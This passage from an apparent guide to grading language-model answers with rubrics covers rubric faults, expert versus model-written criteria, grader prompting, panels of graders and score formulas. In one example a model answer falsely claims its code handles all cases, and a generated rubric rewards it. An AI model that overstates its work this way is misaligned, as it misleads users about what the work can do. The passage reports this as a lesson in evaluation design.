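Aich and colleagues give a decision rule for each of the nine rubric faults on their list, along with examples that pass and fail. They wrote the rules for human annotators, but a rubric's author can apply most of them using only the task and the rubric.

Two criteria overlap if they reward the same thing, such as "warns of stomach bleeding" and "mentions the danger to the digestive system". A criterion is redundant if removing it changes how points are distributed but leaves nothing unjudged. Keeping it would count one fault twice. It is fine for one criterion to depend on another. For example, a file has to be valid JSON, a common data format, before it can contain the required fields, but a valid file can still lack those fields.

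A criterion such as "warns of stomach bleeding and kidney damage" contains two requirements. If an answer mentions only bleeding, one grader may accept it and another may not. Rubric writers can catch this problem by asking whether an answer could meet half of the criterion and, if so, whether the rubric sets a score for meeting half. Splitting a criterion into two isn't always the right fix. The earlier criterion that an answer "mentions aspirin only with a warning about allergies" has to stay whole, because a separate point for mentioning aspirin would reward answers that dangerously omit the warning.

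Essential requirements that a rubric omits are harder to notice because there is no wording to examine. Aich and colleagues recommend listing everything the task requires, then checking that a criterion covers each item. In one of their examples, the task is to write a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone, grammar and spelling, so an email of any length without a subject line could get full marks.

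A criterion that every answer meets is not among their nine faults, and finding one requires real answers. For *FinResearchBench II*, a benchmark of financial reports, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) had ten commercial products write a report on each of 104 questions. Language models turned the reports into 14,450 yes-or-no criteria. Three graders agreed on the verdicts for all ten reports on 3,687 of the criteria. Every report got the same verdict on 1,087 of these, and that verdict was "yes" for 1,056. Removing those 1,087 criteria widened the gap between the best and worst products from 25.6 to 36.4 percentage points without changing the products' ranking.

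A criterion that every current answer meets may still be essential. If all of today's models warn of stomach bleeding, a criterion that requires the warning doesn't separate them, but it would catch a future model that leaves the warning out. A team can keep such criteria as a separate safety check.

Aich and colleagues also borrow statistics from educational and workplace testing. The simplest is the content validity ratio, which Lawshe published in 1975. Each of *N* panel members votes on whether a criterion is essential, and *n* of them vote yes:

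content validity ratio = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

If four of the five panelists vote yes, the ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6. It is 1 if everyone votes yes and negative if most vote no. A low ratio suggests that the criterion should be moved or dropped. However, the result depends on the quality of the panel, and Aich and colleagues used personas played by a language model.

The researchers tested their statistics on the damaged rubrics that Claude Opus 4.8 had difficulty diagnosing. A simple classifier used 17 statistics to identify the fault correctly in 75.0% of cases, compared with 56.7% for Claude. The classifier had an advantage, because it used the change in each statistic relative to the undamaged rubric. Claude was not given the undamaged rubric, and someone writing a new rubric would not have one.

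When the researchers merged pairs of criteria in the test, the average relevance of the criteria rose, because a merged criterion relates to more of the task. A team that revises its rubric to raise average relevance will therefore tend to bundle criteria, so it should also track the number of criteria.

### Rubrics written by experts and by models

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but a model can draft a rubric for any question in moments. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how good such drafts are. It has 1,147 instructions, each with two answers and a record of which one people preferred. The researchers selected hard cases, such as pairs where the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged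 their lists.

Language models then had to pick the better answer without a rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human rubric. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the results for four of the seven models:

| Grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
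| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Human criteria raised accuracy by about 27 points for most models, and by 22 for Gemini 3 Pro. Since each grader and its instructions stayed the same, the difference comes from the criteria. The gain was more than 60 points on safety questions, which make up 7% of the benchmark. With generated rubrics, graders were right in only about 25% to 30% of those pairs, well below chance. With human rubrics, which spelled out when a model should refuse, they were right in over 90%. If a rubric rewards only complete and helpful answers, graders will keep preferring an answer to a question the model should have refused.

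This also happened in a case outside safety. A user asked for Java code to convert SQL database queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and to handle all cases. Handling all cases isn't realistic, so the human rubric required the answer to say so and to state which cases its code covered. The generated rubric instead required the code to handle all cases and to use particular programming tools that the user hadn't mentioned. With this rubric, the grader rejected an honest partial solution and accepted one that falsely claimed to be complete.

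Five methods of generating rubrics reproduced between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the criteria they generated matched nothing in the human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, but that label is too harsh in general because experts also leave out useful criteria, as the maintainers in *DOGBENCH* did.

Dhole and Agichtein illustrate the difference more fairly with a question from a woman in labour at a rural health post without surgery. A small model wrote sensible but general criteria, such as acknowledging uncertainty where appropriate. The physicians gave points for telling her to raise her hips and not push the umbilical cord back if it came out first. Showing the model expert rubrics for similar questions reduced the share of physicians' criteria that it missed from 56% to 41%, although it also repeated itself more.

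More computing did not close the gap in *RubricBench*. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four generated rubrics per instruction and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with only two randomly chosen human criteria. Chen and colleagues conclude from results like these in their survey that more computing will not fix generated rubrics, and that a bad rubric may be worse than no rubric.

A better method may narrow the gap, however. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reduced it on the same benchmark from 24.1 points to 0.3 with the grader unchanged, though human rubrics were still better on safety. Several months later, the method in *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) still trailed human rubrics by 21.8 points on *RubricBench*, but by only 4.1 on HealthBench. The 27-point gap therefore describes particular methods on pairs chosen to be difficult, and should not be read as a fixed limit on what models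 can write. *From Cases to Criteria* also found that one generator matched the human criteria less closely than another but led to more correct choices, which is a reason to judge a rubric by its performance as well as its resemblance to an expert's.

### What generated rubrics are good for

Some 2026 results clearly favour generating rubrics with models. In *FinAutoRubric*, experts write general guidance once, and models produce the rubric for each question. One model researches the correct value for every criterion, a model from another developer rechecks the sources and calculations, and the system calls in a person when the checks fail. On three finance benchmarks, scores from FinAutoRubric's rubrics tracked scores from expert rubrics as closely as the best competing generator's scores did. In-house analysts also preferred FinAutoRubric's rubrics in a blind review.

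In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders wrote their own rubrics before seeing the generated ones. They rated every generated rubric acceptable or mainly acceptable, though that is a low bar. The automated scores correlated with human scores at only 0.54, but the human graders did not agree with one another much more closely.

Generated rubrics also work for training. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the method described in *RubricHub* to write new rubrics for the medical questions in an existing training set. A model trained with the new rubrics scored 62.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.7 for the same model trained with the old ones. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, so the improvement was not limited to generated criteria.

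Skalnes and colleagues tested this carry-over directly, with a method they call interventional transfer. They took 105 HealthBench questions and had GPT-5.6-Terra answer them. Three other models wrote a rubric for each question. GPT-5.6-Terra then edited each answer as little as possible so that it met every criterion in a generated rubric, and a separate grader scored the old and new versions against the physicians' rubric. If the generated rubric captures what physicians want, the score should rise. The measure is

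transfer = (expert criteria met after the edit − expert criteria met before it) / expert criteria not met before it

If an answer met six of ten expert criteria before the edit and seven after it, the transfer is 1/4, or 25%.

The actual figures were lower, and only the rubrics by Claude Opus 5 produced a statistically significant gain, of 11%. When the researchers instead edited the answers to fail every generated criterion, the answers lost 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had met. Skalnes and colleagues conclude that generated rubrics are useful for noticing when answers get worse but are a poor target for improving good ones. More common comparisons, such as matching criteria by meaning or correlating scores, had rated all three generators as middling and had not shown this difference.

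Part of the second result is unsurprising, since an answer that fails every reasonable criterion is probably bad by any standard. But a similar pattern appeared in a version of the test that changed one criterion at a time. When GPT-5.6-Terra edited an answer to meet a generated criterion the answer had failed, in 82% to 87% of cases the edited answer met none of the expert criteria that the original had failed. When the model edited an answer to fail a generated criterion the answer had met, in 47% to 57% of cases the edited answer still met every expert criterion that the original had met.

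This seems to contradict the training results in *RubricHub*, but the starting points were very different. Li and colleagues began with a base model that scored 22.8 on HealthBench, and a weak model can learn a lot from criteria that a strong one already meets. If that explanation is right, generated rubrics are a particular problem for benchmarks, which need to separate strong models from each other. That depends on the criteria that good answers still fail, and generated and expert rubrics had least in common on those criteria.

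Generated rubrics are therefore better used as drafts than as final versions. *Rubricon* (2026) refines generated rubrics by checking how they score example answers. It still recommends that experts always review the result, which it says takes far less time than writing a rubric from scratch. Given the results on safety, reviewers could start by asking when a model should refuse, ask for missing information or say that the task is impossible.

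### Why agreement does not make a rubric valid

Agreement between graders does not prove quality, but a team with no expert rubric for comparison may treat it as proof. Luan and colleagues kept a criterion only if three models agreed on all ten reports, and called the final 2,600 criteria "gold". To check the graders, three financial analysts with about ten years' experience judged a sample of 4,052 verdicts. When the analysts all agreed with each other and the models did too, the two groups gave the same verdict 98.7% of the time.

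This is strong evidence that the models can apply the criteria as the analysts do. But the analysts only judged whether each report met a criterion, not whether the criterion mattered. Graders can agree perfectly on a criterion that measures the wrong thing, as with the made-up journal references earlier. Luan and colleagues define "gold" as reproducible and informative, and don't claim that every criterion is correct.

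Selecting criteria by agreement could make a rubric worse. In the same study, a grader changed its verdict between runs more often on criteria about insight than on criteria about following instructions. A rule that removes any criterion with at least one disagreement will tend to remove insight criteria more often, so the rubric will measure insight less.

Graders can also share the same mistake. In the SQL example, any number of graders could correctly agree that the honest answer failed to handle all cases and still misjudge the answer. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues found that graders usually noticed when an edit made a scientific claim cover more cases, but mostly missed edits that made the claim more certain, so a panel of such graders would agree that those edits had changed nothing important.

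How closely models agree with people depends on the rubric. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five models with three human raters on answers to questions about culture. On a rubric about the quality of the work, which was relatively easy to verify, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among people. On two subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66% as high. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) report in *Learning to Judge* that models applied their own rubrics fairly consistently but agreed less with each other and with people.

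Better wording can widen this gap. The *HelpBench* team had human scores to check its revisions against. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested revision without human labels and found that clarifying the rubric made graders agree more with one another but no more with people. The same paper cites a method that did improve agreement with human labels, by removing criteria on which graders disagreed. A team therefore needs some human judgements to tell whether a revision that makes graders agree more with one another also makes them agree more with people.

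A team can test validity more directly by trying to break the rubric. *PReMISE* (2026) does this as part of its rubric audit. It counts an answer as a successful attack only if the answer gets a high score and a separate check confirms that it violates what the criterion was meant to measure. The ibuprofen rubric would fail such an audit. An answer could begin with the first warning, explain all three risks in plain words, list the symptoms to watch for, and still recommend twice the safe dose. Every grader would mark all six criteria as met. The rubric needs a seventh criterion about the dose, and measuring how well graders agree on the other six would not reveal this.

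## Getting a verdict from an automated grader

One criterion for the ibuprofen question reads "The answer warns that ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding." To apply it, a program has to send the criterion and an answer to a language model and get back a verdict it can count. Choices made in this step can change the score, such as how many criteria the model judges at once and what the program does with a reply it can't use.

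### One call, step by step

Rao and Callison-Burch publish the default prompts of Autorubric, their grading toolkit, which makes it possible to follow a call from start to finish.

The first part of the prompt is the same for every yes-or-no criterion. It instructs the model to act as an expert judge, decide whether the answer meets a single criterion, and ignore how good the rest of the answer is. The model should accept answers that use different wording with the same meaning or meet a requirement only by implication, but it should be strict about facts.

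The second part of the prompt changes with each call. It contains the criterion, the answer, and a label that marks the criterion as positive or negative. The team can add the user's question and a reference answer. The label is meant to keep the model from assuming that "met" always counts in the answer's favor. If the criterion is "The answer recommends more than the safe dose", a verdict of "met" counts against the answer. The prompt explains that the model only has to decide whether the answer does what the criterion describes. An answer that mentions a double dose to warn against it does not meet this criterion.

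The model replies in JSON, for instance:

`{"criterion_status": "MET", "explanation": "The answer warns that the tablets 'can make your stomach bleed'."}`

The program counts the first field and stores the second for people to check. Rao and Callison-Burch caution that such explanations are rationalisations after the fact. In this format the verdict comes first, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand is explaining a decision it has already made. The quotation is still useful because a person can quickly check whether the answer contains it.

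For a criterion with several levels, the model picks from numbered options. Many models tend to pick options in certain positions, so the toolkit shuffles the order while keeping each option's value fixed.

Some replies never arrive or are cut off. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, which used the same toolkit, reports nine failures in 5,003 single-criterion calls to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The toolkit recorded three of the nine as "not met". Three wrong entries in 5,000 do no harm, but if a provider has an outage while a program is grading one model's answers, recording failures this way would wrongly lower that model's score. It is safer to repeat a failed call, leave the verdict blank if it fails again, and publish the number of blanks.

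### When the grader cannot decide

Autorubric also allows a third verdict, "cannot assess". The prompt limits it to cases such as a missing attachment or garbled text, and rules it out when an answer fails the criterion. The team then has to choose how to score an abstention. Suppose an answer meets two of four equally weighted criteria and fails one, and the grader abstains on the fourth. By default, the toolkit skips the fourth criterion, so the response scores 2/3, or 0.67. If the abstention counts as a failure, the score is 2/4, or 0.50. If it gets half credit, the score is 2.5/4, or 0.63.

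Skipping a criterion is fair if the benchmark is at fault, for example because the program never gave the grader a spreadsheet it needed. If the answer itself is unreadable, "not met" is the better entry, because skipping the criterion rewards the answer for being unreadable.

Abstentions are a poor guide to a grader's uncertainty. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three low-priced graders (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) abstained on fewer than 1% of criteria. When the researchers resubmitted a tenth of the answers with identical prompts, the graders changed between 7% and 14% of their verdicts. Repeating the prompt is therefore a better way to find doubtful cases than relying on abstentions.

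### One call or many

A program can prompt the grader in three ways. It can send the whole rubric in one call and request either a single overall score or a separate verdict on each criterion. Or it can make a separate call for each criterion, as Autorubric does by default.

The main argument for grading each criterion in a new call is that it avoids the halo effect. A grader can't mark down an answer's tone because of a wrong dose if it never sees the two criteria together. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for this effect in 12 models that graded student essays. After a statistical adjustment for essay quality, a grader's ratings on different criteria still correlated at .26 on average, with a range from .15 to .49. But these correlations depend on which raters are analysed together. For the same human raters, they were .00 to .26 when the researchers analysed them alone and .36 to .59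 when they analysed them with the models, so the study can't establish whether models suffer from the halo effect more than people do.

Separate verdicts also let the team measure the grader's error rate on each criterion. If the grader is right 95% of the time about stomach bleeding but 70% of the time about plain language, the team knows to reword the plain-language criterion or have a person judge it. A single call that returns a list of verdicts provides the same information, so this is a reason to avoid overall scores, but not a reason to grade each criterion in its own call.

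*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared the second and third arrangements. The three graders judged 1,021 answers from nine human-graded datasets, once with one call per criterion and once with one call per answer. In 16 of the 27 comparisons, accuracy was the same to within five percentage points. Four showed a clear difference, two in favour of each arrangement, and seven were inconclusive. The two differences that held up best after correction for multiple testing were both on essays by learners of English, where one call per answer was more accurate by about six points.

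The two arrangements produced similar averages but gave different verdicts on 12% to 24% of criteria, which is more than repeating the same prompt would explain. These differences mostly cancelled out, so switching arrangements might barely change a benchmark score, though it could substantially change the verdicts on a particular answer.

Grading each criterion in a separate call took 4.9 times as many requests as grading the whole rubric in one call, but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, because much of the cost is for text the grader writes about each criterion either way. A failed single-criterion call also loses only one verdict, while five failed whole-rubric calls to DeepSeek lost 24.

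### RAND's comparison of five methods

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, reached a conclusion that seems to go against splitting. They tested five methods:

- **Single rubric:** one call with the whole rubric returns one score.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **List of items:** the grader checks each item in a separate call, and the program adds up the results.
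- **Criteria decomposition:** a model breaks the rubric into a tree of weighted sub-criteria.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy searches for the prompt wording with the smallest error on artificial examples.

Experts had scored all four datasets. PERSUADE contains school essays, HarmBench contains responses to requests for harmful content, BioTAQ contains answers to specialised biology questions, and TwistDNA contains records of AI agents trying to order DNA. The grader was measured by its normalised error, which is the average distance between its score and the experts' score, divided by the length of the scale. A grader that is off by 0.6 points on average on a scale from 0 to 6 has an error of 0.10.

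The headline result, that the single rubric reduced this error by 9 to 25 percentage points, shows the effect of a better grading model rather than a better method. The baselines also received the single rubric but used weaker graders, GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA and an older model called Prometheus on HarmBench. Dev and colleagues themselves attribute Prometheus's poor results mainly to its old base model.

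To compare methods, one has to hold the grader constant. These are the errors for the single rubric and for whichever way of splitting it the researchers used on that dataset, with two of their five graders:

| Dataset | How they split the rubric | GPT-4.1, single → split | Claude 3.5 Haiku, single → split |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | Decomposition | 0.134 → 0.136 | 0.136 → 0.180 |
| HarmBench | Decomposition | 0.098 → 0.235 | 0.133 → 0.387 |
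| BioTAQ | List of items | 0.120 → 0.144 | 0.263 → 0.155 |
| TwistDNA | List of items | 0.038 → 0.086 | 0.060 → 0.081 |

Splitting the rubric still loses in most rows, and it never beat the single rubric with any of the five graders. The kind of rubric is probably part of the reason. The PERSUADE experts had given each essay one holistic rating from 1 to 6. On HarmBench, three people had each judged whether the response did the harmful thing, and the researchers added up their votes. No one had scored sub-criteria in either case. OpenAI's o4-mini generated them, and an algorithm set their weights using 85 artificial examples. The human reviewers changed nothing. A poor result could mean that splitting is a bad idea, or that these sub-criteria and weights were wrong.

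On BioTAQ, the experts worked from lists of up to 22 specific items. Separate calls helped the three weaker graders there and slightly hurt the two stronger ones, but with only 48 answers, most of these differences are within the margin of error. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to handle many criteria at once. The TwistDNA results don't fit this explanation, because all five graders did worse there with a list of items.

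The age of the graders may also matter. The researchers left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, because they cost more and many don't allow the settings that make results repeatable. A reasoning model can go through a rubric item by item within one call, so it should gain less from a program that does the same. The near-tie between the two arrangements in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, whose graders date from 2026, is consistent with that.

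RAND's advice to start with the single rubric makes sense when people gave one overall score and the aim is to reproduce it. It offers little guidance for a benchmark like HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria one by one. There, a capable grader can return a verdict on every criterion in one call. Making a separate call for each criterion is worthwhile if the grader is weak or if a trial on human-graded answers shows that it helps.

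### What the grader needs to know

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, argues that the grader's own ability hardly matters if the rubric is good. The experiment tests ANY-TO-BENCH, a tool that turns examination papers into benchmarks. A strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads each paper once and extracts the questions, official answers and marking rules. Cheaper models then do all the grading.

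Lin took 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations, in eight subjects including mathematics and Chinese. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered them at low, medium and high reasoning effort, producing six sets of answers. Lin added a blank set and a set of the official answers. Each of the six combinations of model and effort level then graded all eight sets three times. Lin counts the marks for one question as one verdict, so this produced 24 × 8 × 6 × 3 = 3,456 verdicts.

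The graders always gave the blank set zero, and they gave the official answers 99% of full marks on average. For the six sets in between, 95.6% of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers and 0.2% from differences between the graders. Most of the rest came from particular graders disagreeing about particular answers. Raising Luna's effort when it wrote answers increased its mark by 0.143 of full marks. Raising a grader's effort changed the marks it gave by at most 0.006, but made it more consistent from one run to the next. Expensive graders, including Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores as cheap ones.

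Next, Lin removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and had the same graders mark the same answers again. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than the grader (the intraclass correlation, whose formula comes later).

| What the grader saw | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
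| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria changed almost nothing, but removing the official answer as well made the graders disagree and raised the marks by 0.074. The marks still separated good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question, which a grader can solve for itself. On questions that a grader can only check against the official answer, the spread of marks fell to about a third of what it had been. Reasoning effort also began to matter again, because a grader without the official answer has to work it out.

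In the second experiment, nearly all the benefit came from the official answer rather than from the rubric, which the title credits. The experiment was also small. Three of the 12 questions were writing tasks with no official answer to remove, and only five questions separated the writers well enough for Lin to compare the spread of marks. No human marked any of the answers, so the high reliability shows only that the graders agreed with one another. Whatever guidance the graders had, they put the six writers' essays within 0.04 of one another. Without human marks, we can't know whether the essays were about equally good or the graders couldn't tell good prose from bad.

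Examination questions are also easier to grade because they already have a written answer. A question about a father's chest pain has no official answer, so specific criteria have to supply the facts, and Lin's result is no reason to remove them. The result does suggest that a team with limited time to improve a grading prompt should add missing facts before refining the descriptions of levels.

### Bunched and tied ratings

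One problem with ratings on a scale is that models use very little of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 open models rate pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts, scoring each response separately and without a reference answer. GPT-4 had already preferred one response in each pair.

Most ratings were high. On a scale from 1 to 10, some of the strongest graders gave even the worse responses an average between 7 and 8. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B rated the better response higher in 50.1% of pairs and rated the two equally in another 42.5%. The ratings were also unstable. Across ten ratings of the same response, even the steadiest graders gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time.

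*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced a remedy that uses information the rating throws away. Before a language model writes a number, it assigns a probability to every number it might write. The program reads these probabilities and averages over them:

weighted rating = sum over all levels of (level × probability of that level)

Suppose a grader rates two answers from 1 to 5 with these probabilities, and levels 1 and 2 have none:

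| | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Most likely rating | Weighted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 4 | 4.10 |
| Answer B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.65 |

For answer A the sum is 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.70 + 5 × 0.20 = 4.10. A program that records only the most likely rating gives both answers a 4, although the grader came close to giving answer B a 3. The weighted rating breaks this tie, and it doesn't depend on which number the model samples.

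Girrbach and colleagues compared weighted ratings with ordinary ratings from 1 to 10, with ties in the ordinary ratings broken at random, on ten sets of paired responses. Llama 3.3 70B picked the preferred response 80% of the time with weighting and 76% without. Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, did so 80% and 74% of the time. But weighting lowered Qwen3 14B's accuracy from 74% to 64%, because its probabilities were a poor guide to quality, and failed completely with Prometheus, because that model didn't answer with a bare number. Weighting also did little to improve the correlation with ratings by people or GPT-4, which for Llama was 0.60 with weighting and 0.61 without.

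The method is therefore worth trying but isn't a safe default. It also requires the probabilities, which many commercial providers don't give. A team can approximate the result by running the call many times and averaging the ratings, but this costs many times as much. A benchmark may not need the probabilities or the repeated calls, because over hundreds of tasks a better model will get more 5s and fewer 3s even if most of its answers get a 4. Ties do more harm when a program has to choose between two answers to the same question.

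### Graded examples in the prompt

A grader's prompt can include graded examples, much as human examiners learn a standard from sample scripts. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this with university students' answers to chemistry questions. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the teaching assistants on 78.0% of 819 verdicts without examples and on 80.7% with five. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but introduced 32 new errors. The toolkit balances the examples between "met" and "not met" so that the grader doesn't learn that most answers pass.

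Results on *CHARM-100*, a set of chatbot conversations, were less encouraging. Removing the examples lowered accuracy by 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.6 for Gemini, but raised it by 2.1 for the much weaker LLaMA 3.1 8B. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller ones may be due to chance.

*Xpertbench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses examples that take more work to produce. For each task, experts grade an answer by GPT-5 on every criterion and write down their reasons. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives all of this before it grades another model's answer to the same task. Its rate of agreement with experts was 52 percentage points higher than its rate of disagreement, which would mean 76% agreement if every case counted as one or the other. ByteDance states that this is significantly better than grading without the example but gives no figure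 for the comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the example helped.

Examples in the prompt can also shift a grader's scale by accident. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a case from grading a financial assistant, where adding one sample of a 4-point answer to the prompt changed the scores of other, unrelated answers. A benchmark that uses examples should include one for every score level, keep the same examples for all models, and treat a change of example as a change of grader.

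### Panels and shared errors

A majority vote among several graders can be more accurate than a single grader if they make different mistakes. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If all three are wrong on the same answers, voting takes three times as many grader calls and the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

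In practice, adding graders or repeating the same one has improved results little or not at all. On *CHARM-100*, a panel of three models from different developers matched 57.1% of the reference labels, while Gemini alone matched 60.4%. Asking the same model several times raised Gemini's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2 to 4 points. In Lin's experiment, average reliability was 0.923 with two graders and 0.922 with six. The least reliable pair had a reliability of 0.869, so a second grader mostly protects against an unlucky choice of the first.

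*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* shows why votes achieve so little. Jev, the study's main grading model, returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. It graded all nine datasets for about six cents, while the three language models cost between $1.84 and $20.59. Jev's accuracy did not differ significantly from the language models' in 19 of 27 comparisons. In the other eight, Jev was more accurate in four and less accurate in four.

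The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with ordered levels. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, even though Jev is built so differently. If the errors were independent, the figure would have been about 50%, even allowing for each model's tendency to rate too low or too high. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the errors 94.8% of the time, and higher reasoning effort didn't help either.

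Some of these errors may come from faulty human labels. In the six of seven datasets with several raters per answer, the raters had disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. A second model of Jev's type, Perplexity's Decider, repeated the language models' mistakes on most datasets but not on the learners' essays, where it chose the exact level 47% of the time, compared with 14% to 30% for the language models. The researchers could not explain that result, but it shows that the task did not make the shared mistakes unavoidable.

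The same study simulated a cheaper alternative to a panel, in which Jev grades everything and passes only its uncertain verdicts to a language model. On seven of the nine datasets, this matched the best language model for less than half its cost. However, it hardly improved accuracy. The largest gain over the best single grader was 2.7 points, with a cut-off chosen in hindsight. This method can't correct Jev's confident mistakes, which matter most, because it passes on only the uncertain verdicts.

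Price is therefore a poor guide when choosing a grader. An expensive model may be better on a particular rubric, but this has to be shown by comparing its verdicts with human ones. If all the graders make the same mistake, neither a bigger model nor a larger panel will reliably expose it. When a team sends verdicts to people for checking, the sample should therefore include some on which the graders all agree, as well as those on which they disagree.

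## Combining verdicts into a score

After the grader returns its verdicts, a program combines them into a score for each response and a score for the whole benchmark. The formula determines how much one quality can make up for the lack of another, so two reasonable formulas can rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

### The standard formula

In the usual scheme, each criterion carries points. They are positive for things an answer should contain and negative for things it should avoid.

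response score = (points earned + penalties) / sum of all positive points

For a criterion with several levels, the team gives each level a value between 0 and 1, and the answer earns that share of the criterion's points for the level it reaches. Penalties are negative numbers, so they lower the total. The program then clips each task's total to the range from 0 to 1 and averages over all tasks to get the benchmark score.

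Dividing by the positive points puts every task on the same scale before averaging, which is necessary because rubrics vary widely in size. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. Its rubrics, written with the papers' authors, have between 94 and 2,551 entries. If each paper counted in proportion to the size of its rubric, the paper with the largest rubric would have 27 times the influence of the one with the smallest, and more than a fifth of the benchmark score would depend on it. The drawback is that a single criterion counts for much more in a short rubric. With equal points, one wrong verdict moves the response score by 0.2 if there are five criteria, but by less than 0.01 if there are 150.

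Benchmarks also differ in where they clip. Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit clips every response score. Inspect Evals' public reimplementation of the medical benchmark *HealthBench*, according to its documentation, lets single answers score below zero and clips only the final average. Suppose model X scores 0.9 and −0.4 on two questions, while model Y scores 0.3 on both. Clipping each response raises X's −0.4 to 0, so X averages 0.45 and beats Y's 0.30. Clipping only the average leaves X at 0.25, below Y.

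Clipping each response's score at zero means a harmful answer scores no lower than a blank one, whereas clipping only the average lets a harmful answer cancel credit the model earned on other tasks. Clipping only the average seems right for medical advice, but the size of the effect depends on how many penalties the rubric's author happened to write. A rubric with 10 positive and 40 negative points allows a score of −4, which can cancel four perfect answers. A team that uses this method should calculate the lowest possible score on each task and look for outliers. The choice of method matters most on hard benchmarks, where many answers score close to zero.

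If a rubric contains only penalties, there are no positive points to divide by. Rao and Callison-Burch then start the answer's score at 1 and subtract the share of penalty points it incurs. A rubric with positive criteria can be reduced to penalties by accident if the grader abstains on every positive criterion and the toolkit skips them. An answer that avoids all the penalties then gets full marks.

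### Penalties and caps

Inspect Evals illustrates the formula with a question from a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles and worried about low blood sugar. The rubric has six criteria, shown here with two hypothetical answers:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why patients need insulin | 5 | Met | Met |
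| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | 7 | Met | Met |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends asking a health professional about doses | 4 | Met | Not met |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | Met | Not met |
| Gives an overly complex explanation | −2 | Not met | Not met |
| **Response score** | | 14/22 = 0.64 | 12/22 = 0.55 |

Answer A covers everything but contains an invented clinical fact, while answer B leaves out two useful points but invents nothing. A scores higher under the standard formula. If the benchmark instead caps any answer with an invented fact at 0.5, A's score falls to 0.5 and B scores higher.

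The standard formula deducts 8 points for an invented fact, but an answer can make up for this elsewhere. A's 10 points for needles and doses more than offset the deduction. A penalty of 11 points would have put B ahead without any cap, so the order depends on a number that the rubric's author may have chosen quickly. The effect of the penalty also varies by task. Here, 8 points lower the response score by 0.36, but on a task with 100 positive points they would lower it by only 0.08.

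The cap keeps the score of any answer with an invented fact at or below 0.5. This suits faults that make an answer unusable, since reassurance about needles doesn't help a patient who acts on a made-up dose. But the cap has no effect on an answer that would have scored 0.45 anyway, and it increases the penalty when the grader wrongly reports an invented fact. If that happens to an otherwise perfect answer, the score falls to 0.64 under the standard formula and to 0.50 with the cap.

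A cap also needs a narrower criterion than a penalty. The criterion "Invents clinical information" covers both a made-up insulin dose, which could kill someone, and a made-up figure for how many patients use insulin pens, which probably would not. A team could split the criterion, cap the score for the first kind and only deduct points for the second.

Negative points penalise faults without giving an answer credit for avoiding them. If the rubric instead awarded 8 points for inventing nothing and 2 points for avoiding needless complexity, it would have 32 positive points, and an empty answer would earn both awards and score 10/32, or 0.31.

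*DOGBENCH*, the benchmark of software documentation, uses both penalties and a cap. Liu and colleagues call their penalties deduction-only guardrails. Inventing a command costs a point, and not inventing one earns nothing. Each requirement that applies is worth one point:

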